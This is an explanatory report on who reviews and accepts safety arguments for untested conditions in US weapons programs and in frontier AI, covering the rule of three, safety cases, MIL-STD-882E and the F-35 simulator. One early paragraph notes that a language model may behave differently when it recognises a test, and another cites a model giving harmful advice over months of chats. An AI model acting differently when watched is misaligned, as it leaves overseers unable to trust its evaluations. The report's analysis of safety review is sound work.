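# Who accepts safety arguments for untested conditions in weapons programs and frontier AI

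## What it means to accept a safety argument without a test

A safety argument is reasoning that leads from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Weapons programs and developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, both rely on such arguments. Both also release systems into untested conditions, which are situations that may arise in use but that no test has reproduced. For example, a missile that flew well over a desert range may then be stored in a ship's magazine at sea, and a language model that passed thousands of test prompts is released to millions of people who can type anything. Someone has to decide that the test results, together with some reasoning about what the tests left out, are good enough.

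The US military divides the decision to accept a safety argument without a test among safety boards, test offices, lawyers and acquisition officials. Most of them are outside the program that builds the weapon but inside the same government. AI companies have relied far more on self-assessment, in which the developer writes, checks and accepts its own safety argument. External review, by people outside the organization that built the system, is newer in AI and less settled.

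### Why conditions go untested

Some weapons tests are too dangerous to run. Range crews have to keep debris and stray missiles inside a cleared area, so nobody fires a live weapon in the busy harbor where the ship carrying it will dock. Many more tests are too expensive, since a program that pays millions of dollars per missile can afford to fire dozens but not thousands. Some hazards are rare, and a test team could wait years to see lightning strike while a crew is loading a bomb. Policy or a treaty can also forbid a test, as with explosive tests of nuclear warheads. Finally, testers can copy the jammer an enemy owns today, but the enemy may well build a different one after facing the weapon.

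Even when a weapon is tested, the test conditions can differ from those in service. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing on the US military's standard for system safety, noted that a test may have its own hazards or protective measures. For example, a fire crew beside the launcher is a protective measure that the fielded weapon won't have. Gill also stated that an official's acceptance of a risk is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment. If any of these changes, someone has to reassess the risk.

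The first difficulty with AI models is open-ended use. A safety argument for a torpedo can at least start from a list of the ways people use torpedoes. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected that frontier systems would usually be released widely, to many users who could use them in open-ended ways. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observed that what a model can do also depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it. They added that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

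Long tasks and long relationships are also hard to test. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers check many of their controls on short interactions, while the most severe harms build up slowly. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate ChatGPT conversations in which the model gave harmful advice. Tests of single conversations are poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up across many conversations.

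A language model may behave differently in a test than it does with a customer, because it takes in the text of the evaluation, which often looks like an evaluation. Hardware doesn't have this problem. A fuze, for example, behaves the same whether or not anyone is scoring it. If a model does behave differently when tested, more tests of the same kind won't help, because they all sample its behavior under test.

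### What 300 clean trials show

A hypothetical missile hangs under an aircraft's wing, and the main worry is that its motor will fire before release. The program flies the missile 300 times, and the motor never fires early.

Statisticians use the rule of three for results like this. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* applies the rule to adverse reactions. If none of 100 patients has one, the upper bound is 3%, and if none of 1,000 does, it is 0.3%. For the missile, the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

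If each flight has the same probability p of failure and the flights are independent, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the rule, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 flights, the exact answer is 0.99%.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the program would need about 300,000 flights without a failure, which would take 82 years at ten flights a day. A single failure would raise that to roughly 474,000 flights. With the 300 flights it can run, the program can barely tell good missiles from bad ones. A missile that fails once in 1,000 flights, a hundred times the claimed rate, would still have about a 74% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

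*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical note, reminded surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death that the risk was still not zero. The gap between evidence and claim can be much larger in software. Strigini (2025) recalled that Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist, began asking in the 1980s how Airbus's sales talk had turned a requirement into a claimed fact. The requirement was that Airbus's computerized flight controls fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flights. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion flights without such a failure. Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because doing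 so would require too much testing.

All of these bounds also assume that the trials resemble use. If one flight in twenty will meet icing but none of the 300 test flights did, the data put no limit on the failure rate in ice. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%, and 300 more flights in clear weather would barely lower that figure. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 in icing alone, the program would need 300,000 flights in ice without a failure.

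So reasoning has to supply the rest, and we can calculate how much. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for openly combining the trials with existing knowledge, written down as a prior, which is a probability distribution that states people's beliefs before the test. In the simplest version, prior knowledge counts as if it were m earlier clean trials, and the bound falls from 3/300 to 3/(m + 300). To reach 1 in 100,000, the engineers' knowledge of the missile must count as 299,700 clean flights, which means the 300 actual flights supply a thousandth of the support.

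The other kinds of evidence are not necessarily sufficient. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their earlier work on models of how reliability grows as engineers fix faults, on redundancy and on good engineering practice. Each kind of argument ran into limits as the requirement became stricter. Combining them helps, but not enough to support the strictest claims. Strigini's advice in 2025 was less bleak. He said that writing out the probabilities can show that a claim is outlandish, and then that a more modest one is provable once somebody finds the missing evidence.

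### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is a written, structured safety argument with its evidence, prepared to support a decision. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other dangerous industries adopted it later. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

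A safety case for the missile might set the objective that the motor ignites early less than once in 100,000 flights, with a scope of one motor design on one type of aircraft. The motor can fire only if two switches close. Engineers cycle each switch 3,000 times on a bench under flight-like loads without a failure, which by the rule of three bounds its failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If the two switches fail independently, both will fail together less than once in a million flights (with about 90% confidence, since either bound could be wrong). Supporting the same claim with flight tests alone would have taken three million flights instead of 6,000 bench trials.

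The weak step is the assumption that the two switches fail independently. Suppose both take their power through one connector, and salt water in that connector could close both circuits at once. This possibility is a defeater, a specific doubt that would undermine a step in a safety argument if it were true. If water does get in, multiplying the two failure probabilities is invalid, however many bench trials support them. The program can seal the connector and soak it to test the seal, rewire the switches, or leave the doubt open and tell whoever must approve the flight. Butler and Finelli identified the same assumption in software, where engineers hope that separately written versions of a program will fail independently.

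For AI, the common early argument is inability: the model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried, because it failed tests of the dangerous skills. An obvious objection is that the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover that possibility among others, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. In a purely illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treated a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event killing 1,000 people as already unacceptable. Showing by testing alone that the risk is below that level would take some 30 million system-years without such an event, so developers would have to rely on argument for whatever their tests can't show.

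Critics doubt that an argument can extend so far beyond what has been tested. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has identified, and that it may create a false sense of safety where hazards are numerous and hard to model. Feakins and colleagues favor safety cases but think AI researchers have borrowed the name without the practice. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a clean test before release is one small part of the case. An argument assembled at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision already made. Even Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. It therefore seems to matter a good deal who reads them.

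### Writing, reviewing and signing

A safety argument involves three roles that people often confuse. The writer makes the argument. The reviewer, a person or body other than the writer, checks it for defeaters. The risk acceptor, an official or executive with the authority to do so, signs for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. A reviewer who finds the argument sound has not agreed to bear the risk, and a risk acceptor may sign knowing that the reviewer objects.

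*DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering in weapons programs, assigns assessing and accepting risks to different people. The lead systems engineer identifies the hazards and assesses their risks. The program manager, who is the engineer's boss, may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks require acceptance at the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and high risks require acceptance by the acquisition executive of the military service or of the whole department. The engineer must document these acceptances before the program exposes anyone to the hazard.

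The Department of Defense's older *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* required programs to report residual mishap risk to the appropriate authority for acceptance. The next edition dropped the term "residual risk." Gill attributed the change to the policy on when officials must accept risk. They must accept it before each exposure, at its level on that day, when some planned safety measures may not be in place yet. Accepting the level the program hopes to reach next year does not meet that requirement.

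Buhl and colleagues describe how, in a company, a safety case team, an internal review team and senior management could do the same jobs. Under regulation, one body sometimes both reviews and decides. Less is publicly known about how AI companies decide to use a new model internally before release. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may have little formal governance of that step.

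### Independence, and the power to say no

A reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of software checking that centers on NASA's Space Shuttle, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in development, form their own view of the problem and preferably use their own tools. Managerial independence means that they answer to an organization outside the program and choose what to examine. Financial independence means that someone outside the program controls their budget, so the program cannot cut the review's funding.

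The safety office at the Johnson Space Center was independent of the Shuttle program in management but not fully in funding. It reported to the center's director, but part of its money for software review came from the program. By contrast, the Navy had one of its laboratories write software for the Trident submarine program and a separate laboratory check it. The National Academies counted this as independence of all three kinds, although both laboratories belonged to the Navy.

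The Air Force told the same committee that the further a review team stood from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. In the closest arrangement, which the committee called embedded review, the checkers work beside the developers and report to the same managers. They hear about problems early, but they face peer pressure to approve what the group has already decided.

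Some reviewers can block a system from going ahead, while others can only advise, leaving the acceptor free to sign despite their objections. Written rules can leave it unclear which kind a reviewer is. For serious and high risks, the Department of Defense requires formal concurrence from a user representative, who speaks for the people who will operate and maintain the weapon. Air Force slides from a 2015 conference of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) describe this as a way for users to prevent an acceptance they find intolerable. Gill had called the concurrence a recommendation, and added that the acceptor can still decline the risk. The two accounts are consistent if both the user representative and the acceptor must agree before the system goes ahead. But "recommendation" doesn't usually mean a veto, so a program manager in a hurry could conclude that the user representative's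 agreement is optional.

Five questions are enough to compare arrangements as different as a Navy board and an AI company's executives:

1. Who writes the safety argument?
2. Who checks it?
3. What evidence does the checker demand?
4. Who signs for the uncertainty that remains?
5. What happens when the checker disagrees?

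## The US Navy board that reviews weapon safety

The Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board checks the safety of weapons that the US Navy and Marine Corps are developing or changing. The Navy set it up after fires aboard two aircraft carriers. Soto, a fuze engineer at the Navy's laboratory in China Lake, California, described both in a 2011 briefing. On USS Oriskany in October 1966, a sailor threw a burning magnesium flare back into the flare locker instead of overboard. The fire spread quickly through five decks and killed 44 people. On USS Forrestal in July 1967, a Zuni rocket fired by accident, crossed the deck and hit another aircraft, igniting its fuel. A 1,000-pound bomb exploded 90 seconds later, and 134 people died.

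Two teams on the Forrestal had each bypassed a safety measure, thinking the other measure would still work. The two protections therefore did not fail independently, and the assumption of independence was also the weak step in the two-switch missile argument. Bench tests of either protection would have missed the problem, because the crew had bypassed both.

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which runs the board, has dated the board's founding to both 1967 and 1968. Its *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005) gives 1968, while Caro's *Lessons Learned with the Application of MIL-STD-882D* (2005) gives 1967. In January 1969, a third carrier fire killed 28 people after exhaust from an aircraft starter heated a pod of Zuni rockets. The Navy then began a broader ordnance safety program, which includes heating munitions quickly and slowly,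 shooting bullets at them and checking whether radio energy can set them off.

### Who sits on the board

The Ordnance Safety and Security Activity supplies the board's chair and secretariat. It is part of Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships and answers to the Chief of Naval Operations. The other members come from the fleet, the Chief's staff, the Naval Safety Center, the sea, air and Marine Corps systems commands, the bomb disposal technology division and the Navy's environmental health center.

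The board is therefore managerially independent of any one program, although the commands that develop weapons also hold seats on it. It looks less independent financially. For weapons that two or more services will use, the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) requires the program manager to budget for the reviewers' labor and travel.

Since the late 1980s the board has passed specialized questions to technical panels. One panel examines how a program has analyzed and tested its safety-critical software, and another does the same for fuzes and igniters. The fuze panel's members are mostly engineers from Navy laboratories, and Soto was one of them. A panel's findings become final only when the full board accepts them.

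### What a program has to submit

The program writes the safety argument and sends it to the reviewers as a data package. According to Soto, the package for a formal fuze review was due 21 days before the meeting. The package describes the design, every source of energy in it and every environment the fuze will pass through, from the factory to the end of its life. It also contains the test plan or results, with the number of units, the pass-fail criteria and a justification for the choice of tests.

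Two items deal directly with untested conditions. The program has to justify any claim "by similarity", which says that a part needs no new test because it resembles one that already passed. The program also supplies a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, along with the tree's assumptions and an independent assessment of the tree.

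Some of the panel's criteria are numerical. A fuze must keep its warhead from arming until the weapon is a safe distance from the launcher. The analysis assumes that the warhead explodes at the shortest distance where it can arm. If the chance of a dangerous fragment then hitting a person exceeds 1 in 10,000, the program must seek risk acceptance. Soto's slides also give a limit of 1 in 100 for the probability of the warhead functioning. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, the point below which the military's safety standard generally calls a mishap improbable.

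The review takes four to six hours of discussion, plus two or more hours for the panel to confer in private. The panel presents its draft findings to the program at the end of the review.

### The other services' boards

The Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board is slightly older. The Department of the Air Force (2025) traces it to a safety group founded in September 1965, after a disaster at Bien Hoa Air Base in Vietnam that May. Fourteen commands have a vote on the board, and a member who disagrees with the majority can file a minority report. The chair, a colonel or above from the Air Force Safety Center, votes only to break ties.

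The Army long divided weapon safety reviews among several boards. In 2005 one Army board certified fuzes, another reviewed ignition systems, and a materiel release board made a final check for unresolved hazards. By 2014 the Army also had a Weapon System Safety Review Board that took part in joint reviews as the Navy board's counterpart.

The services review weapons jointly because a weapon that is safe in one service's surroundings can be dangerous in another's. In September 1994 the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower took Army helicopters aboard. According to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, the Army's munitions came in wooden boxes on wooden pallets, a fire hazard on a ship, and its thermite grenades exceeded the capacity of the lockers from which a crew can dump ordnance overboard. In 2001 Army special forces brought ordnance onto USS Kitty Hawk that was unsafe around the ship's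 radio transmitters because it was either susceptible to them or untested near them. The ship had to restrict its transmissions while crews handled that ordnance, which reduced its ability to communicate and to detect and track other craft.

Under the Department of Defense's joint process, the services' boards meet together, issue one set of findings, and record any position that only one service holds. The program submits its package 45 days before the meeting and gets about two hours to present it.

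### When the board does not concur

The Navy board concurs with a design or does not, and it can add recommendations. The program manager replies with the actions taken or planned. If a hazard remains that nobody can eliminate, the program assesses its risk and asks again for the board's concurrence.

A program can go ahead without that concurrence if an authorized official accepts the risk. Caro's chart of the board's place in the Navy assigns risk acceptance to the program manager. According to Soto, when a design reviewed by the fuze panel fails a requirement, the program identifies the hazard and quantifies its risk, and then risk acceptance is requested.

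Under the Department of Defense's joint manual, if there is a deadlock over a finding, each board's chair describes the risk of leaving it unresolved and any resulting limits on use. The program manager then takes the issue to the risk acceptors in the affected services. If they accept the risk, the manager records the restrictions, such as a ban on storing the weapon aboard certain ships, and the boards get copies of the decision. A program can override the boards this way, but it must still go through the joint review before fielding the weapon.

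The Air Force's rules are stricter. No new non-nuclear munition may enter the inventory until the Air Force's chief of safety has certified the board's analysis, although the rules allow waivers through the chain of command. The chief can also withdraw the certification of a munition already in service, on the board's recommendation.

### How the standard handles software

All three services use MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012). For most hazards, engineers rate how severe a mishap would be and how probable it is, and a matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The standard does not rely on this method alone for software, because determining the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" and can't be based on historical data. Engineers instead assess how much control the software has.

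The first step is to rate the severity of a possible mishap. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser harm. Catastrophic is the highest rating, so a mishap that could kill one person is rated the same as one that could kill a thousand.

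Next, engineers place each software function in one of five control categories:

- Autonomous software controls hazardous hardware, and nobody has a planned way to detect a fault and step in before the mishap.
- Semi-autonomous software also controls the hardware, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. Displays that call for an immediate operator response belong here too.
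- Redundant fault tolerant software issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with several independent protections against each hazard.
- Influential software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting on it.
- Software with no safety impact does none of these things.

Severity and control together give a software criticality index, from 1 for the most demanding treatment to 5 for none.

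| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning the design, analysis and test tasks required for software based on the harm it could cause and the control it has. If the program doesn't complete those tasks, the index also determines the risk level the program must record. The last column below lists the Navy's signers, as the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity listed them in 2005.

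| Index | Required tasks | Risk if tasks are incomplete | Who can accept that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High | Assistant Secretary of the Navy for research, development and acquisition |
| 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious | Program executive officer |
| 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium | Program manager |
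| 4 | Run safety-specific tests | Low | Program manager |
| 5 | None | Not a safety matter | Nobody |

For software that nobody can test exhaustively, the standard requires a weapons program to do more analysis as the stakes rise. A program that doesn't do the analysis may not assume that the software is safe.

The 2012 edition is still in force with small changes. GlobalSpec's standards catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the September 2023 change as the most current version. In 2024 DeLuca reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow if the services' safety group recommended it and officials approved. The Department of the Air Force (2026) was still citing MIL-STD-882E in May of that year.

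### A drone that picks its own targets

A hypothetical drone circles over an area, classifies vehicles with a camera and dives on anything it classifies as an enemy missile launcher, without an operator's approval. The mishap to worry about is that it dives on a truck full of friendly soldiers.

That mishap could kill, so it is Catastrophic. If nobody can stop the drone once it has chosen a target, the software is autonomous and the index is 1. If the program adds a video link and an abort button, with enough time to use them, the software may count as semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1, so the change doesn't reduce the program's work. To reach an index of 2, a person or an independent mechanism would have to complete each attack command, with redundant protections behind that step. The drone would then need an operator to engage targets, unless the independent mechanism completed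 the command.

At index 1 the program must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth. If it skips the code analysis, it must document the software's contribution to risk as High, and the program manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for the Navy's acquisition chief to accept. Finishing the tasks does not make the risk Low, because their results go into the ordinary risk assessment, where someone still has to judge how likely the drone is to hit the truck.

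Learned functions fit this scheme badly. The standard defines software as instructions and data together, so the learned numbers inside a neural network count as software. But none of its tasks is specific to machine learning, and neither is any of the thirteen process tasks in the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), the services' guide to applying the standard. An engineer who reads the code of the drone's classifier will mostly find matrix arithmetic, and would find the same arithmetic in a classifier that made the drone attack every truck. The program could therefore complete the code analysis and learn almost nothing about which vehicles the drone will attack.

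The 2018 guide lets a program write more suitable tasks of its own if the buyer and the developer both approve them. A delay hurts those two parties most, so the Navy's software panel has good reason to examine closely what they agreed.

### Who signs, and who has to agree

The Navy's signing levels in 2005 match those in the 2020 instruction on weapons engineering. They apply to all hazards, including those unrelated to software.

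For Serious and High risks, the user representative must also concur. When the services field a weapon, the representative is a command or agency formally appointed to represent its users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed. The Department of Defense's standard requires the representative to be at the same level as the risk acceptor, so a junior officer cannot concur on a risk that an assistant secretary accepts.

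The estimated probability of a mishap therefore determines who can accept the risk. In the standard's matrix, a Catastrophic hazard, meaning one that could kill people, carries Serious risk if its probability is "remote", and the program executive officer must accept it. If the estimate drops to "improbable", generally below one in a million, the risk becomes Medium. The program manager can then accept it alone, even though the manager's own engineers may have produced the estimate.

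In November 2025, the Department of the Air Force moved to close this gap by giving its board exclusive authority to assign hazard probabilities to the munitions it reviews. Engineers working on the aircraft that carries a munition can take credit for extra precautions, but they can't lower the board's probabilities without the chair's written endorsement.

### Does rigor measure safety?

The main objection to level of rigor is that it shows how carefully people built the software but not how often the software will kill someone, which is what the official who signs wants to know. Careful engineers can still implement bad requirements. If nobody thought to require that the drone recognize friendly trucks under snow, every analysis and test could pass and the drone would still attack them. Littlewood and Strigini had already found that arguments from good engineering practice can support only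 reliability claims much weaker than the strictest ones.

The standard warns that the software matrix, although it resembles the risk matrix, "is not an assessment of risk". Its labeling is clearer than in the version Caro showed in 2005, which called the top software category "High Risk" and made the two matrices easy to confuse.

Defenders of the method can reply that rigor is only half of it. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities give software safety two objectives, to build confidence through the right level of rigor and to write safety requirements that target the specific software causes of each hazard. For the drone, such a requirement might forbid arming within 500 meters of the launcher. Engineers can trace it through the design and test it at 499 and 501 meters. The reply is convincing for hazards of this kind, because the safety argument rests on a named cause and a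 specific protection against it.

The safety argument is much less convincing for target selection. A wrong attack would result from some combination of shape, shadow and camera angle that nobody has listed, so nobody can write a requirement against it. Testing gives only weak support, because a weapon that correctly ignored 300 friendly trucks would prove no more than the missile's 300 flights without incident did.

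Analysts who need a failure probability for software often assume it will fail. In conference slides on fault trees, Smith quoted a rule that analysts must set a failure probability to 1 unless they have analysis or a rationale to support a lower one. Suppose the drone also has a hardware lock that keeps the warhead unarmed outside a marked area, and that the lock fails once in 10,000 flights. With the software's probability set to 1, the safety argument relies mostly on the lock, and the chance of an armed attack outside the area could be as high as 1 in 10,000 per flight. That is too high to count as improbable, so the risk is at least Serious.

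The lock does nothing inside the marked area. If a friendly truck is there on one flight in 50, the same assumption gives a 2% chance of a fatal mistake per flight, which would make the risk High. The program can cite its completed tasks to argue for a lower number, but the critics are right that the tasks don't produce one. Level of rigor gives the signer a reason to trust the software, but the signer still has to decide how much to trust it.

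### Faster reviews for drones

In 2025 and 2026 the US military pushed to buy and field small drones much faster, and some safety checks changed. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a July memo, let commanders at the rank of colonel or Navy captain authorize tests of autonomous small drones in controlled environments, in coordination with the installation commander. The permission covers only non-lethal drones, so it would not apply to the target-picking drone above.

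The Army loosened a different check, the safety releases and confirmations that its test command issues to cover a system's hazards before soldiers use it. In the U.S. Army's *ATEC accelerates safety confirmation for Skyhammer c-UAS*, the command reported that it was delegating authorities and waiving requirements. It was also publishing group releases for commercial small drones it had already cleared, and extending or dropping expiration dates for systems that hadn't changed. A group release saves a great deal of repeated paperwork, but it depends on the claim that the drones in the group are alike in every way that affects safety.

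The Air Force directly shortened its board's review for urgent needs of any kind. Under the November 2025 rules, a program that can't wait for normal certification may get a memorandum from the board's chair instead. The memorandum lists each hazard and assigns it a rate of occurrence, even if the program hasn't finished the usual work to verify the design. The chair can delegate signing the memorandum, but to no one below the board's executive secretary. If a hazard threatens an aircraft, authorities outside the board's chain of command must endorse the wider risk analysis, and the operational risk acceptor then decides. The program manager must start seeking full certification within 180 days, but the rules set no deadline for obtaining it.

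## The Pentagon office that judges operational tests

The services' safety boards look for ways a weapon could hurt the wrong people. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a civilian official in the Pentagon, considers the broader question of whether the weapon will work when ordinary troops take it into combat. The services run operational tests, in which typical users try a weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. The director's office approves the test plans, sends observers and writes its own judgment of the results.

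### Why Congress created the office

In 1971, Congress first required the Department of Defense to report operational test results. According to the National Academies, the deputy secretary of defense then told each service to assign its operational testing to a field command independent of the developers and the eventual users. Each command reported to its service's chief of staff. This separated the testers from the program, but the chief who received a bad report could also be the weapon's main supporter.

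In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office above the military services to judge their operational tests. Members of the Senate and House armed services committees trace the decision to scandals over poor testing in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They cite the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the testing office.

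### What the law lets the director do

Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President can remove the director but must give Congress the reasons. The director can take a concern directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and the staff are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons.

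The office is therefore managed independently of the programs it judges, although it belongs to the same department. It is less clearly independent financially, because the program under test pays for the test. The law partly makes up for this by letting the director reject a plan that sets aside too little money.

No operational test of a major program can start until the director approves the plan in writing. The director also decides how many units the program must buy for testing. The manufacturer's employees can't help conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do when the weapon is used in war, such as maintaining it.

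After the test, the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if it can accomplish its mission, and suitable if troops can keep it running and use it safely in the field. In DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the office's yearly entry on the stealth fighter, one suitability measure is the average flight hours between critical failures, which include every failure that makes the aircraft unsafe to fly. The program manager must also hear quickly about any safety problem a test uncovers, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk, a legal information site.

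Congress gets the same report as the Secretary, who can attach comments but can't edit it. The director's report has force because, under the U.S. Code, the department can't make a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production until Congress has received it. Programs normally begin with this stage, making small batches that supply test units and let the factory work out its methods.

A report that the weapon failed still meets the legal requirement, though, and an acquisition official makes the production decision. The law also doesn't keep an unfinished weapon out of combat. If the department decides to use one before the full-rate decision, the director has to report as soon as practicable afterward.

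DOT&E fairly often finds that the testing itself was not fully adequate. For the 34 programs that ran tests in fiscal 2023, it judged the testing adequate for 24, partially adequate for 7 and inadequate for 3. Over the previous seven years, it found about two-thirds of the tests it assessed to be adequate.

### Threats that no test range has

The office's most thoroughly documented problem with an untested condition involves the F-35. The fighter has to survive the air defenses of a "near-peer" adversary, a country whose forces roughly match those of the United States, but no American test range has those defenses.

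The ranges could reproduce only part of the threat. Test teams flew groups of two, four and eight F-35s against radar signal emulators, ground units that imitate the signals of modern air-defense radars. In 2019 and 2020, the program moved 13 of its 16 emulators from Nevada to a range off California for four trials of the F-35's ability to jam and attack air defenses. But a real adversary would have more kinds of equipment, some of them newer, and would place it closer together. In its fiscal 2020 report, DOT&E concluded that the only other way to evaluate the F-35 adequately was in actual combat against such an adversary.

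The office therefore required trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Pilots sit in cockpits and fly a model called "F-35 in a box", which runs the aircraft's software. Other models simulate the terrain, the friendly aircraft and weapons, and the enemy.

The test plan called for 64 simulated trials. In 11, the F-35s defended against enemy aircraft, and in 22, against cruise missiles. The other 31 were attacks that combined fighting enemy aircraft, striking ground targets and destroying air defenses.

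DOT&E noted in fiscal 2022 that those 64 trials made up 42 percent of the mission trials it required, which implies a total of about 150. The rest took place in real aircraft. Under the statute, an assessment based only on simulation does not count as the operational test a program must complete, so a program can use a simulator to supplement its flight tests but not to replace all of them.

### Checking the simulator against real flights

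Before anyone could score a simulated trial, the simulator needed its own review, which the Pentagon calls verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that engineers built the model they meant to build. Validation compares the model with the real world. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is good enough for a stated use. It resembles risk acceptance, but the risk is that people will believe a wrong result from the model.

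Flight data was central to validating the simulator. Instruments on the aircraft and the emulators on the ground recorded open-air trials, and engineers could compare those records with the simulator's behavior. DOT&E warned that without such data, the simulator might misrepresent the F-35's performance and mislead pilots, Congress and the officials deciding on production.

Suppose an F-35 on a test range detects an emulated radar at 100 kilometers. Engineers recreate the flight in the simulator, and the simulated F-35 detects the radar at 130 kilometers. The model is wrong, and a pilot who trusted it would expect 30 kilometers more warning than the aircraft gives. If the simulated F-35 also detects it at 100 kilometers, the engineers have evidence that the model is right for that radar, altitude, and flight path. They can repeat the comparison for other radars and flights.

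They cannot repeat it for twenty of the newest enemy radars working together, because the range cannot provide that condition. The safety argument for that condition has to start from models that matched the flights and intelligence about enemy equipment, and conclude that the whole simulated battle is realistic. A defeater for that step would be an interaction that appears only among large numbers of radars. More simulated trials wouldn't expose it, since all 64 used the same models and would share the same error.

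The validation team started with individual components. By October 2022, the accreditation authority had rated 74 percent of the component evidence packages as likely to pass, and the team had moved on to checking that the models interacted correctly. It still had two deficiencies to fix before the trials.

After years of delays, the operational test team proposed an unusual remedy in late 2022. According to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test center, the testers joined the validation team and took over management of the simulator program. This sped up accreditation but reduced the testers' independence somewhat, because they were now helping to vouch for the simulator they would use to judge the F-35, much as embedded reviewers work beside developers. They had a motive to get the simulator right, since a bad one would have ruined their own test.

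On September 1, 2023, an executive committee for the F-35's operational test accredited the simulator "with limitations". The simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, in its models of the F-35, the battlespace, and other friendly and enemy forces. The director's office reviewed the testers' plans to work around the deficiencies, decided that the testing would still be adequate and approved the remaining trials. Pilots completed them by September 21.

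The office wanted the simulator validated against flights, with a list of known defects and a reason why each wouldn't spoil the result. It didn't require the simulator to be perfect. This is a reasonable standard for evidence about conditions nobody can create, and much stricter than accepting an engineer's assurance that the model looks right. Like any safety case, such evidence can't cover defects that nobody has found.

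### Over 900 aircraft before the verdict

The F-35 simulator was supposed to be ready by the end of 2017. In its fiscal 2018 report, DOT&E still expected the full-rate production decision in fiscal 2020. Contract problems, trouble getting the models to work together and pandemic travel limits delayed the trials until 2023. DOT&E delivered its classified report in February 2024, and the under secretary for acquisition approved full-rate production in March, about four years later than DOT&E had forecast. DOT&E calculated that by then the factory had been producing F-35s for nearly thirteen years, in fifteen lots.

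Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft during the delay. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the company had produced over 900 F-35s by the time the trials ended, while the program was still formally in low-rate production. In May 2021 the head of the program, Lieutenant General Eric Fick, told a conference, "We are effectively at full-rate production today." According to Defense Daily, he said formal approval would mainly blunt criticism.

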